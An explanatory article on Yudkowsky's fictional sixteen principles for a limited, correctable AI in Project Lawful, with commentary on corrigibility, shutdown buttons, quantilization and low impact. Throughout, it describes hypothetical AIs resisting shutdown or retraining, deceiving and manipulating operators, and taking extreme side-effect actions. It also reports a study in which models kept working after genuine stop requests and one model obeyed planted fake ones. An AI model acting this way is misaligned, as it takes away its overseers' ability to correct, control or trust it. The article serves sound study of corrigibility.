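# Dath ilan's stopgap AI: Yudkowsky's fictional principles for a limited, correctable machine

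## The fictional world and how the list was published

Dath ilan's stopgap AI is a fictional design for a limited, correctable artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it in June 2022 as a list of sixteen principles in his online novel *Project Lawful*, which readers also call *planecrash*. In the story, an invented civilization named dath ilan would follow the list if an emergency forced it to build a powerful AI before it knew how to build a good one. The research problem behind the list is real, and Yudkowsky had already written about parts of it in nonfiction. Nobody has built a system to the list, so the case for and against it rests on argument, not experiments.

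### Corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it does not resist when the people responsible for it try to correct it, modify it or shut it down. The forum user brook noted in *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* (2023) that usage varies. For example, *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions only a tendency to let humans change an AI's values. The broader sense is the relevant one for Yudkowsky's list, since one of its principles is about stopping the machine.

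An AI can resist being changed even if it has no survival instinct. *Corrigibility*, an article from the online encyclopaedia Arbital that the forum LessWrong now hosts, explains why with the example of a stamp collector. Suppose an agent ranks its options by a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and that this number is how many stamps are in its collection at the end. Its operators propose to change it so that it collects bottle caps instead. If the agent expects a thousand stamps with its present goal and a dozen after the change (the figures are only illustrative), it will rank the change lower and avoid it if it can. The same reasoning applies to most other goals. It also gives the agent a reason to deceive its operators. If the agent has a utility function U but its operators believe they gave it a different one, U′, it does better by U if they never find out,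 or if it can persuade or force them to leave U in place.

*Corrigibility* rejects two obvious repairs. The first is to make the agent uncertain about its own utility function, in the hope that it will look to people for guidance. But suppose an agent seeks human happiness and has narrowed the meaning of happiness down to the effects of either a certain opiate or a certain stimulant. When people fight off the opiate, the agent updates its beliefs and hands out the stimulant. It still resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because the programmers' mistake was in the hypotheses they gave it, and its uncertainty does not extend to that mistake. The second repair is to add a penalty for manipulation. An agent with a strong incentive to manipulate people will then tend to find a similar course of action that has the same effect but falls just outside the definition of manipulation. The paper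 therefore aims for an agent that has no incentive to deceive in the first place.

The article also describes a stronger version, in which the AI would actively help the people correcting it, for example by rebuilding a broken shutdown button. The basic definition leaves this out because people might well prefer a passive machine to one that works hard to assist its own shutdown.

### Project Lawful and dath ilan

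*Project Lawful* is a glowfic, a story whose authors take turns posting replies on a web forum. Each reply is called a tag. Yudkowsky writes as "Iarwain", mostly opposite an author who goes by Lintamande, and the story is about 1.8 million words long. Its hero, Keltham, dies in a plane crash in dath ilan, his home world, and wakes up in Golarion, a world of gods and magic from the role-playing game Pathfinder. The country he wakes up in serves Hell. The list appears in a digression about dath ilan.

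Dath ilan is older than the novel. According to the wiki article *dath ilan*, Yudkowsky introduced it in an April Fools' Day post, claiming to be an average person from a parallel Earth. He later rebuilt it on the premise that the median person there is Eliezer Yudkowsky. Dath ilan has a billion people, one world government and technology no more advanced than Earth's, but its people are much better at acting together. The Keepers, who are trained far more rigorously in reasoning than everyone else, serve as a counterweight to the government.

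The Basement of the World is dath ilan's secret project to build a superintelligent AI. *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, a collection of passages from Yudkowsky's fiction, includes what appears to be its founding scene. The highest Keeper meets the nine Legislators and then the 324 Representatives, and tells them that Civilization must slow or halt several technologies and accept much more surveillance. She also says that about a fifth of its smart people, present and future, should pretend to burn out or retire, then work in secret. She does not give her full reasoning, because nobody has yet set up the means to keep it from spreading.

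### The two routes

As long as it has time, the Basement plans to build what the story calls a god, and to get it right. *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility* (Udell, 2022) reprints the passage that describes the plan. The first version of the machine can be imperfect, but it must be good enough to reach exactly the right goals by examining and correcting itself. However, self-correction can settle on more than one set of goals. A machine with slightly wrong goals could reflect on them, find them consistent and keep them permanently, across a million galaxies.

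The Basement's researchers fear losing even one percent of the achievable future. Thomas Kwa asked in a comment on the post whether this meant a future 99% as good as it could be, or a 1% chance of destroying everything of value. Udell had assumed the first, a fear of locking in imperfect values. The researchers are in no hurry. Each generation in dath ilan is more intelligent than the last, and the Basement wants another generation of researchers before it tries anything for real. Life there is tolerable in the meantime, and people who would rather not live through it can choose cryopreservation.

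A central principle of this first route is "unity of will": the makers and the machine should want the same things, so that the machine needs no restraints. Yudkowsky argues that designers who feel the need to limit their creation must expect the unlimited version to oppose them about something, and should ask why they are arranging computing power so that it will hurt them unless something holds it back. For example, suppose designers let a program examine only ten thousand candidate plans because they believe the harmful ones lie further on. Their safety then depends on the order in which the program reaches the candidates, and the limit won't protect them if a harmful plan that scores well turns up at number 600.

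People would stay in control of the finished machine because the machine itself valued coordination among many agents, which is roughly what other worlds mean by democracy. It would not answer to a trusted committee with the power to control it.

Yudkowsky restricts this reasoning to the first route. The story's example of an emergency is an asteroid or dark comet that dath ilan's astronomers had missed. The Basement would then build the Thing, also called a Limited Creation, to solve that one problem and stay within its bounds, with human operators who could correct it or switch it off. Nobody could safely put it in charge of a galaxy. Its makers would avoid making it conscious if they could, because dath ilani would regard a conscious machine as their child and dread failing to do right by it.

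By the standard of unity of will, restraining the Thing means admitting that it might otherwise do harm. The Basement would accept that only if time were short, which is also why it has not built a Thing to keep in reserve. A dath ilani saying holds that people who build a bomb "have no right to be surprised when it explodes", whatever safeguards they add. A stored Thing would be dangerous every day but useful only in an emergency. Dath ilan therefore develops only the theory, which cannot go off by itself and which there would be no time to invent in an emergency.

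### The same division in Yudkowsky's nonfiction

Yudkowsky had made this distinction years earlier, on Arbital in 2015 and 2016. He described a "task-directed AGI", an artificial general intelligence that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. Its opposite is a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called the order-following kind a "Genie".

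A task AI looks easier to make safe than a Sovereign. It can stop and ask its users what they meant, and it needs only as much power as the task demands, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Telling a machine what counts as curing cancer without killing the patients is hard, but it may still be simpler than giving it a complete account of what is good. Yudkowsky thought the gain was real but small, making an impossible problem merely an insanely hard one.

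Yudkowsky also saw a drawback to a task AI. Its operators are tempted to misuse it for as long as they use it, while the makers of a Sovereign face that temptation mainly during development. None of the sixteen principles deals with misuse by the operators, presumably because the story is set in a civilization that can trust its own experts. The Basement does closely follow his advice on the order of research. He wanted researchers to think about Sovereigns first, write down every problem they found, and only then check which ones a task AI would ease, because people who start from the task AI tend to drop problems too soon.

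Yudkowsky held out little hope for either route on Earth. In *AGI Ruin*, published on 5 June 2022, two weeks before he announced the list, he divided alignment, the work of getting an AI to act as its makers intend, into much the same two approaches and called both unworkable. One is a Sovereign built on "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. He argued that human values are too complicated to teach a machine on the first try. The other is a corrigible AI that does not want exactly what people want but still does not take over. He considered this less hopeless but still lethal, because resistance to correction follows from the same general reasoning that makes an AI good at reaching goals. *AGI Ruin* compares this to training a system on arithmetic until it picks up the general structure of the subject, then trying to make it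 answer 555 to the one sum 222 + 222. The exception may survive on the training problems, but it will very likely break on new ones.

Part of Yudkowsky's evidence was that researchers at MIRI, his own institute, had looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself, but did not find one. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important*, Raemon (2025) recalled that MIRI had brought in some quite smart people and talked to others who thought the toy version was easy, and that MIRI said this experience was the real reason it was confident the problem is hard. One group's failed search is fairly weak evidence about what is possible, and Yudkowsky did not claim that the problem was impossible to solve. In his story, the Basement solved it long ago and considers it elementary.

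The two worlds differ mostly in how much time they have. *AGI Ruin* suggests that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Earth has no such book, has to succeed on its first critical try, and would have about two years between when one developer could destroy the world and when five more could. Dath ilan has in effect stopped to write the book. According to *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, Yudkowsky confirmed that he thinks dath ilan would solve alignment in 97% of worlds.

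Yudkowsky also sets different standards for the two worlds. In dath ilan, the Basement dreads losing one percent of the future, whereas for Earth he would accept a powerful AI that did its job with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also sees a different job for the AI on Earth, the single large task of preventing anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, so Earth is already in the emergency that dath ilan only prepares for.

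### The texts

On 19 June 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that he was writing the list and challenged readers to produce a better one before it came out. He described it as an afternoon's work for a single tag, with an hour or two of polishing at most. Because he wrote it so quickly, readers can rely only so far on the exact wording of the principles. He guessed the tag would be about 1,500 words, and it came to 2,169. He said he had written up only some of the items more seriously before. As far as he knew, he had invented every principle of this kind except Jessica Taylor's quantilization, in which a system picks from the best small fraction of its options instead of insisting on the very best, and myopia, which he could not trace to anyone in particular.

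Udell reprinted the list on LessWrong on 22 September 2022 with the story around it. The compilation has three parts: the account of the Basement and its plans, the sixteen principles, and a later passage in which Keltham guesses that the goddess Pharasma began as somebody's botched attempt to build a powerful being.

Christopher King posted the list again in April 2023, with a heading for each principle and the story's own short summary, which gives most of them one sentence each. The summary has fifteen entries because it omits the sixteenth principle, the hard problem of corrigibility. Yudkowsky ends the list by warning that nobody in the Basement would try to build "that last principle" into a Thing in a hurry. King's version puts the summary between the sixteenth principle and this warning, so the warning seems to refer to the summary's last entry, domaining, which is the fifteenth principle.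 Udell's text keeps the original order, which makes it clear that the warning is about the sixteenth.

Eight of the principles limit the Thing's task, search and side effects (taskishness, mild optimization, bounded utilities and probabilities, low impact, myopia, separate questioners, conservatism and shutdownability). Seven restrict its thinking and keep that thinking readable (unpersonhood, conceptual legibility, operator-looping, whitelisting, behaviorism, distance from designs that could turn against human values, and domaining). The last is the hard problem of corrigibility, which the Basement rejects for a rushed machine.

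## Principles that bound the task, the search and the side effects

Yudkowsky explains several of the principles with an animated broom ordered to fill a cauldron. The example comes from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse gives a broom this job and it keeps adding water until the workshop floods. When he tries to destroy it, the broom repairs itself and makes helpers that go on pouring.

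### Taskishness

The Thing's job must be limited in space, time, and the knowledge and effort it requires. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* had already defined a task in much the same way. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always produces more paperclips.

Whether filling a cauldron is a task depends on how the order is worded. Suppose the broom's utility function gives 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm and 0 if it isn't, and the broom picks the plan with the highest expected utility (the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities). Expected utility is then the probability of success. After a few buckets the cauldron looks full, but the broom puts that probability at 99.9% rather than 100%, because its camera might be faulty or its memory corrupt. Another bucket might raise it to 99.99%. That gain is less than a thousandth,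 but the utility function has no penalty for effort or a wet floor, so adding the bucket is still the better plan. The same reasoning applies to the buckets after it.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to specify how long the cauldron must stay full and to treat a 99.9% chance of its being full as no worse than a 99.99% chance. Arbital suggests a rule that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of getting the cauldron 90% full. Once a plan meets that threshold, a more certain one has no advantage, so the broom can stop.

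The limits also apply to the machine's internal work. It would list ten members of a category, never all of them, and it would stop searching for a strategy when it found one or when five minutes had passed. Without such limits, a minor routine, such as one meant to maximize memory efficiency, could get out of control as the broom did.

Max Harms, who proposes training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, went through the list in 2024 and doubted that open-ended work is always dangerous. He thinks an AI could safely guard a tomb indefinitely, as long as something else in its design keeps its impact low. Without that limit, a guard that maximizes the tomb's chance of staying intact has the same problem as the broom, because it can always build another wall to improve those odds.

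### Mild optimization

A task with limits can still have terrible solutions. Flooding the whole workshop also fills the cauldron, so it passes the 95% test.

Mild optimization restricts the search. The Thing looks for an adequate solution and stops once it has one. It may look for the best solution only in a small formal space that its makers knew when they wrote the program, never in a model of the world that it learned. Yudkowsky argues that a hard search ends up at extreme solutions. Pushing one quality to its limit also pushes correlated qualities, and extreme forces and conditions are more likely to break something.

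Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why it isn't enough to tell the machine to accept any adequate plan. A plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also clears a 95% threshold, so the rule permits mild plans without requiring them. It also permits the machine to build a second machine that maximizes, or to turn itself into one, if that is an easy way to do the job.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a worked-out alternative. It takes the plans that would be ordinary in the circumstances, ranks them by expected utility, and chooses at random from the top fraction, such as the best 1%. Suppose there are 10,000 equally ordinary ways to fill the cauldron, and one of them is a disaster that the broom's utility function mistakenly rates highest. A maximizer would always choose the disaster, while a quantilizer choosing at random from the best 100 plans would choose it one time in a hundred.

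The same arithmetic gives a general bound. Choosing from the top fraction *q* multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 1/*q*. If harm is always zero or more, it follows that:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of an ordinary choice

With *q* at 1%, the factor is 100. If an ordinary choice carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten thousand, however badly its utility function misjudges the disaster. The bound is little help if ordinary plans are already risky, or if the job needs a plan so unusual that *q* has to be tiny. According to Arbital, a quantilizer would also tend not to achieve good long-run outcomes that are currently very improbable, which would be a problem for a Thing whose job is to deflect a comet. The quantilizer's main attraction is that, unlike the broom with a 95% threshold, it does not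 treat becoming a maximizer as just another acceptable plan.

### Bounded utilities and probabilities

The Thing's utilities run from 0 to 1, and its normal work should use most of that range. It should also ignore probabilities below some floor. Yudkowsky gives 0.0001%, or one in a million, as an example.

Without these limits, a very unlikely event can dominate the calculation if the stakes are large enough. Suppose a full cauldron is worth 1, and the broom assigns a penalty of 10¹⁵ to a cosmic disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance. The expected loss is 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁹, or a million times the value of a full cauldron. The broom will then neglect the cauldron to do anything that might slightly reduce the chance of disaster. On a scale from 0 to 1, the disaster can lower the score by at most 1, so the expected loss is at most 0.000000001 and the broom still acts to fill the cauldron.

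The scale would not be enough if all ordinary outcomes sat close together on it. If a full cauldron and an empty one differed by only a ten-billionth, the one-in-a-billion disaster would again dominate the machine's decisions. This is presumably why Yudkowsky wants normal operation to cover most of the range.

The floor works as an alarm. If an event with a probability below one in a million still seems to matter to the plan, the Thing should throw an exception, a programming term for stopping normal operation and signaling an error. Yudkowsky considers it a worrying sign if the machine cannot find an adequate plan without considering such events, even when it claims to be preventing them.

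Harms agreed that utilities should have bounds but doubted the probability floor. He would let the AI recognize when it will score badly unless something very unlikely happens, and then have it fall back on trusted behavior, such as thinking harder or asking for help. The two proposals are closer than they look, because a machine has to calculate a tiny probability before it can raise an alarm about it. Another weakness of a floor is that it depends on how the machine divides up the possibilities. If the machine splits a one-in-a-thousand danger into ten thousand equally likely variants, each has a probability of one in ten million and falls below the floor.

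### Low impact

Under the low-impact principle, the Thing looks for solutions with few side effects beyond those that come with any non-extreme way of doing the job. If its task were to fill a cauldron, for example, it would look for a way that doesn't flood the workshop. Yudkowsky admits that this principle is much easier to name than to define mathematically.

If designers instead listed the side effects they consider bad, the list would depend on everything people care about, and it could miss dangers that arise only when the machine gains new abilities. Arbital's *Low impact* describes the hope that "big" is a simpler idea than "bad". It also tries out a formula that penalizes each plan according to how far its expected outcome departs from what would happen if the AI did nothing.

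This fails when the AI minimizes the distance. Suppose someone asks it to cure a patient's cancer. A patient who survives will meet people, spend money and change the world in ways that a dead one would not. The AI can therefore get closer to the outcome in which it did nothing by curing the cancer and then making sure the patient dies anyway. In Arbital's larger examples, an AI that cures cancer everywhere might kill enough people to keep the global death rate steady, or spread across galaxies to keep everything else on its expected course.

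Exempting the consequences of success from the penalty doesn't help. If an AI paints all cars pink, its operators want people to be able to notice, but the same exemption would cover self-replicating machines in the paint. Separating acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones brings back the question of what is good, which low impact was meant to avoid. Yudkowsky's wording in the story avoids this by allowing whatever effects are typical of non-extreme solutions. Arbital had already described a problem with that idea: an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to prevent a release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown would cause one. Stuart Armstrong noticed a different gap. If two AIs share a job, and each would finish it alone if the other did nothing, each can calculate that its own work makes almost no difference.

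The penalty also needs an upper limit, even for a plan that would destroy all of reality. Otherwise the broom will again spend its time on tiny chances of enormous impacts. Someone once wrote an impact penalty on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero, which would make the penalty enormous. Yudkowsky, lost for words, said "Aaaaaaaaaaa" and waved his hands at the denominator.

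Harms thought low impact was more straightforward than Yudkowsky suggests, and he was struck that the list leaves out reversibility. The omission matters because a large change that people can undo may be less dangerous than a small permanent one. The abortability principle partly addresses this, but only for plans still under way.

### Myopia

Myopia means dividing a job into stages that each take a limited time and end in a state with a short description. A separate instance of the Thing handles each stage and plans no further than that stage's result. For example, one broom might fill the buckets and another empty them into the cauldron. Yudkowsky is tentative about this principle because not every job can be divided this way.

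A machine that plans beyond its current stage could use that stage to prepare for a later one. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI that expects further assignments uses the first to set up a weather-control system in secret, so that its later actions will disturb the weather less and count as having a lower impact. It might also influence its programmers to give it easier assignments. An instance whose goal ends with its own stage gains nothing from either scheme. Yudkowsky's earlier *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) makes a looser version of the point, limiting such an agent to short-term goals.

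Harms did not have this principle on his own list. He accepts it if it only means that an AI shouldn't spend much time thinking about what people will do with its output. But he points out that an AI often needs to know the purpose of its work to be useful and to avoid ruining things. The Basement partly addresses this by having a separate checker look further ahead.

### Conservatism

If an ordinary banana will solve the problem, the Thing should use one rather than a genetically engineered superbanana. Likewise, in each small piece of its reasoning, it should choose solutions that it estimates to be unsurprising. But it should not look for the least surprising solution, because a solution at the extreme of any scale may be strange in some other way.

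The Arbital article *conservative concept* begins with an AI that learns that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. The rule "odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative than "all odd numbers", which also fits but includes enormous numbers that are nothing like the examples. An AI that has seen five good burritos might likewise put botulinum toxin in the sixth if none of its examples taught it to avoid poison. A conservative AI would stay close to the good examples, so its makers would not have to think of every poison in advance. It would also buy ingredients and cook them instead of assembling a burrito with nanomachines.

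Conservatism could catch some plans that the impact measure misses. A plan to turn all reachable matter into pink cars would include steps such as taking stars apart, which are unusual enough for the AI to flag them for its users. But ordinary methods can be harmful too. *Conservative concept* gives the example of a conservative planner that might use heroin to make people smile, because heroin is an existing drug.

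Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned this whole approach in comments on Yudkowsky's 2016 overview. He wanted to leave most of these problems to machine learning. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid them. He also expected a conservative AI to be at a significant disadvantage against an unrestricted one. His alternative depends largely on the AI applying what it learns from rejected plans to plans unlike any that people have reviewed, and Yudkowsky expects training to fail in those cases.

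Harms asked how conservatism differs from mild optimization, and he treats conservatism as a recurring theme in his other principles. The two overlap, but a machine could satisfy one and violate the other. A mild optimizer might stop at the first adequate plan even if it is bizarre, while a conservative machine might search very hard among ordinary methods.

### Shutdownability and abortability

The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, which shares its title with the Arbital article, gives five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. Yudkowsky wrote it with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. The agent's utility function must:

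1. give it an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button;
2. give it no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button;
3. give it no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to;
4. lead it to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise have it pursue its normal goal.

The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. If the agent expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If it expects 20 from shutting down, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Utility indifference tries to make carrying on and shutting down worth the same to the agent. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that keeps the button working but wants neither to cause nor to prevent its use.

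The version in *Corrigibility* adds a correction to the agent's utility after the button is pressed, so that the agent expects as much utility as it would have without the press. The agent therefore plans as if nobody will ever press the button, and it won't give up any utility to make sure that the machines it builds respond to a shutdown command. It can also have a reason to press the button itself. Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But if the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent scores its plans by what happens when the button stays unpressed, so it values this plan at 10. *Corrigibility* suggests that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but it describes the other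 fault as harder to repair. It offers no solution that meets all five requirements.

The Basement considers this problem elementary. In the list that Udell reprinted, it also asks for an off-switch in every design and strategy the Thing produces, so that operators can abort them one at a time or all at once with little further impact. In *Abortable plans* (2016), Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines to paint a car. Turning off the AI might leave the nanomachines running, whereas an abort command would make all of them, including any copies, quietly destroy themselves. How well the command limits further impact depends on how well impact is measured.

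Even "off" needs a definition, because an AI constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped all its heavy machinery at once. In *Shutdown problem* (2016), Yudkowsky also wanted to rule out an AI that leaves behind a hidden copy to finish the job, or takes over all the matter in the universe to ensure the original stays off.

Outside the story, researchers are still working on the shutdown button. Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well in whatever time it has but doesn't prefer to have more, so it gains nothing from blocking a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents scored close to the maximum both for collecting coins in the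 time they had and for showing no preference about how much time they got.

Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. In one example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and it takes five steps to collect both coins. An ordinary agent extends the game, but a neutral one chooses between the two lengths at random and so collects fewer coins on average. The loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more coins. This might matter less for a Thing with a short task, although the Basement would probably not want it to choose the length of a comet mission at random.

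Current AI models usually stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted stop requests into records of software and computer tasks. They collected 63,000 responses from seven models that could check whether a request came from their trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on one set. Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, often because they had work to finish. In runs without the check, stopping too readily was also a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests planted in its task data. These tests cover the first of the five requirements much better than the others, since they did not examine whether a model would prevent a request from being sent or build machines that ignored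 one.

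## Principles that restrict what the AI thinks about and keep it readable

A machine with a small task and a working off-switch can still reason in ways nobody can follow, or about things that are dangerous to think about. Most of the remaining principles deal with how the Thing reasons. The exception is unpersonhood, which comes first on Yudkowsky's list for a moral reason.

### Unpersonhood

The Thing must not have qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how pain feels. The rest of the list describes something that people build for one job, confine, inspect and switch off at will, and it would be wrong to treat a person that way. Harms agrees, and compares making a person corrigible to slavery. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that qualia would make the Thing unsafe, and Harms considers the question largely separate from safety and leaves it aside.

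In a comment on Udell's post, jacob_cannell objected that designers may not have this choice. Either experience comes automatically with intelligence, or it is an illusion that does nothing, or there could be philosophical zombies, beings that act exactly like people but experience nothing. On this view, intelligent machines will probably be people whether or not their designers want them to be.

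Richard Kennaway replied that qualia might come from some specific mechanism that nobody on Earth knows and that a capable machine might not need. Raemon understood Yudkowsky to believe that qualia arise when an algorithm models itself modeling itself. That would limit what a machine could do without qualia, but designers might still achieve a lot by dividing the work carefully among subsystems.

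jacob_cannell answered with an argument from evolution. If this self-modeling were neither useful for intelligence nor an unavoidable side effect of it, evolution would probably not have kept it in everyone. Some humans would then lack qualia and, by the list's standard, would not be persons. Raemon was willing to accept that some humans might lack qualia, and said there were other reasons to treat them as persons, such as cooperation. jacob_cannell thought this eroded the moral distinction that the principle relies on.

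Raemon's better reply was that evolution may have given every human the same mechanism for qualia, while designers have control that evolution lacked. Aircraft, for example, fly without the feathers that every flying bird uses. But nobody can check a machine for qualia without knowing which mechanism to look for. In the story, the Basement has this knowledge, and its experts would dismiss the idea of a world that built a limited AI without it, because a world so ignorant of cognitive science would die anyway.

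### Conceptual legibility and operator-looping

Operators should be able to understand the Thing's plans by looking inside it. Yudkowsky therefore wants solutions, at every level of its thinking, to have reasonably short descriptions in the operators' own concepts. A plan to push a comet at one point for nine days would qualify, unlike a plan made up of a million unexplained numbers.

If humans can't understand a plan, the Thing can report it only by sending the operators a message meant to put their brains into a state it has defined as "understanding". A false explanation might do that better than a true one. Harms called this principle excellent and added it to his own list.

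Operator-looping means that people do part of the thinking themselves. They need the Thing because they can't do the whole job, but they should take over a key or dangerous step if this doesn't make the machine uselessly slow. That step must be legible to them. Harms supports keeping people involved in important decisions, but he was unsure about extending this to any piece of reasoning and wanted to see an example where doing so was worth it. One candidate is predicting how people will react to a plan. If the operators make that prediction, the Thing has less need to learn how people think.

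### Separate superior questioners

Under the myopia principle, a solution-finder with a one-day job looks only one day ahead, so it can't check whether its plan will cause trouble next year. Yudkowsky would give that check to a separate part of the Thing, which answers yes or no and sets off a simple warning. This checker can be somewhat more powerful than the solution-finder and look further ahead, because it doesn't design anything. It must not use the solution-finder's algorithm for finding safe solutions, since it would then probably miss the same problems.

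The Thing also must not use the answers to shape its solutions. Otherwise it would in effect be searching for plans that pass the check, including harmful plans that the questioner doesn't recognize as harmful. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant described a similar problem in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), with an AI that designs a city's transit system. If the AI knows a lot about transit and little about people, a design that looks good to human reviewers probably is good. If it has also learned what reviewers approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

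Separation reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the operators will presumably reject a plan that sets off a warning and ask for another. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 plans are harmful and the questioner misses one harmful plan in a hundred. About ten harmful plans will pass, along with the one good plan. The check is useful only if the solution-finder already produces mostly safe plans.

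Harms thought the division might catch bad reasoning in one part before it spread to the rest, but that it would also make the whole system less intelligent. In his deliberately cartoonish example, a designer builds cars and an evaluator warns people about long-range effects. Each car contains an AI that can design more cars, and these AIs will conspire once the cars are on the road. The designer sees no problem because it doesn't think about the wider world. The evaluator does, but it can't see the designer's thoughts and doesn't notice the AI in the car. A single system would have known about the AI and recognized the danger.

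Yudkowsky's wording allows a partial fix. He restricts what the questioner's answers may influence, but he doesn't forbid the questioner to read the solution-finder's reasoning. A questioner that could read a legible design might find the hidden AI, but it would have to understand both car design and what such an AI might do after its release. Domaining discourages that kind of combined reasoning.

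### Whitelisting and domaining

Wherever the Thing draws a boundary, it should list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. A broom might have permission to handle one bucket, one well and one cauldron. If its makers listed forbidden objects, it would be free to use anything they forgot to list. Harms liked this as a rule of thumb but thought it too strict to apply to every part of a system. An AI that sorts objects by whether they are heavier than a feather does not obviously need to store the answer as a whitelist.

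Domaining applies the same idea to knowledge. The Thing should learn only what it needs for its task and do most of its thinking within one subject at a time. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine designing a molecular manipulator-head, a tool for moving molecules, should not think about its operators while it works. If it combined the two subjects, it might choose a design partly for its effect on the people reviewing it.

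Harms's car example applies here too, since a machine that keeps its subjects apart can miss dangers that involve more than one of them. Some jobs are also hard to confine to one subject. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that a transit system is for people, so even a description of the task contains information about them. Deflecting a comet is easier to confine because it is mostly physics and engineering.

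### Behaviorism

Behaviorism, in Yudkowsky's sense, means that the Thing does not model other minds at all. Arbital compares such a machine to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's school, who avoided talking about what went on inside people's heads. Yudkowsky's main example is an attack by hostile aliens who never come near dath ilan:

1. The Thing considers that aliens might have foreseen that dath ilan would build Things, and might be running simulated copies of them.
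2. A copy could not tell that it was in a simulation. If the Thing expects 999 copies for every real Thing, it concludes that it is almost certainly a copy.
3. The aliens control what happens in the simulation. They will give the Thing the worst score it can get unless it writes its plan for filling the cauldron in a way that influences the operators as the aliens wish.
4. The Thing writes the plan that way. If it is the real one after all, it has now manipulated the real operators.

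Suppose an honest plan scores 1 in the real workshop and 0 in a simulation, and the manipulative plan does the reverse. The honest plan then has an expected utility of 0.001 and the manipulative one 0.999. Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 doesn't prevent this. Neither does the floor on probabilities, because the Thing no longer considers the simulation unlikely. Yudkowsky expects several of the other principles would stop the attack if they worked, but he thinks it would be better if the Thing never modeled the aliens.

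The aliens don't have to send a signal, because they can manipulate the Thing through its own beliefs about them. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* gives three conditions for the attack. The AI must reason about what causes its sensory data. It must also expect distant superintelligences to care about our part of the universe and to reason as if their choices determined what an accurate model of them would choose. Finally, its goals must depend on its beliefs about its surroundings. An AI that tries to do what its programmers really want is vulnerable in this way, because the aliens can change its beliefs about who the programmers are.

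In the comments on that article, Christiano thought it futile to stop a sophisticated AI from considering such scenarios, and more promising to make it robust against them. He regarded a near-certain belief in being simulated as a failure of learning, because the AI should have learned to drop the belief after a hundred predictions based on it had failed. Yudkowsky replied that the belief might be true of most copies. If an AI would give in only when its beliefs were accurate, the aliens would have a reason to run the simulations, which would take few resources compared with what they stood to gain. A method that removes only false beliefs would then not help.

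Modeling minds has other dangers. An accurate model of a mind that breaks the rules must itself break them, and it could escape the part of the machine that contains it or leak information. The model might also be conscious. Yudkowsky had warned in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that an AI's models of people might themselves be people. A Thing without qualia could therefore still violate the purpose of unpersonhood by modeling conscious minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such harm "mindcrime", a term Arbital extends to detailed simulations of alien civilizations.

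Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a slightly looser version, an AI that can model minds only in ways its makers have approved. It could still understand physical objects and technology very well, which might be enough for some important jobs. But the article calls this a "very severe restriction" because it rules out many obvious ways of teaching an AI what people want, even when their orders are limited.

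A restriction on modeling people would also be hard to enforce. The machine would need a reliable way to notice whenever it was modeling a human or something that humans had partly affected. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject, but Arbital describes an AI that tries to start a new model of people once a second, which would mean 86,400 requests a day. Christiano doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also thought that if an AI became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, something deeper was wrong with it.

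Harms called a complete ban an extreme overreaction. He argued that it conflicts with conceptual legibility, since explaining a plan requires some idea of how the listener sees things, and with operator-looping, since the Thing has to know what its operators can do. The Thing also needs to distinguish the command "shut down" from a sentence that only mentions the command, such as "when I say 'shut down' you need to turn off". He thinks an AI that can't represent its operators' wish to correct it would probably not be corrigible at all.

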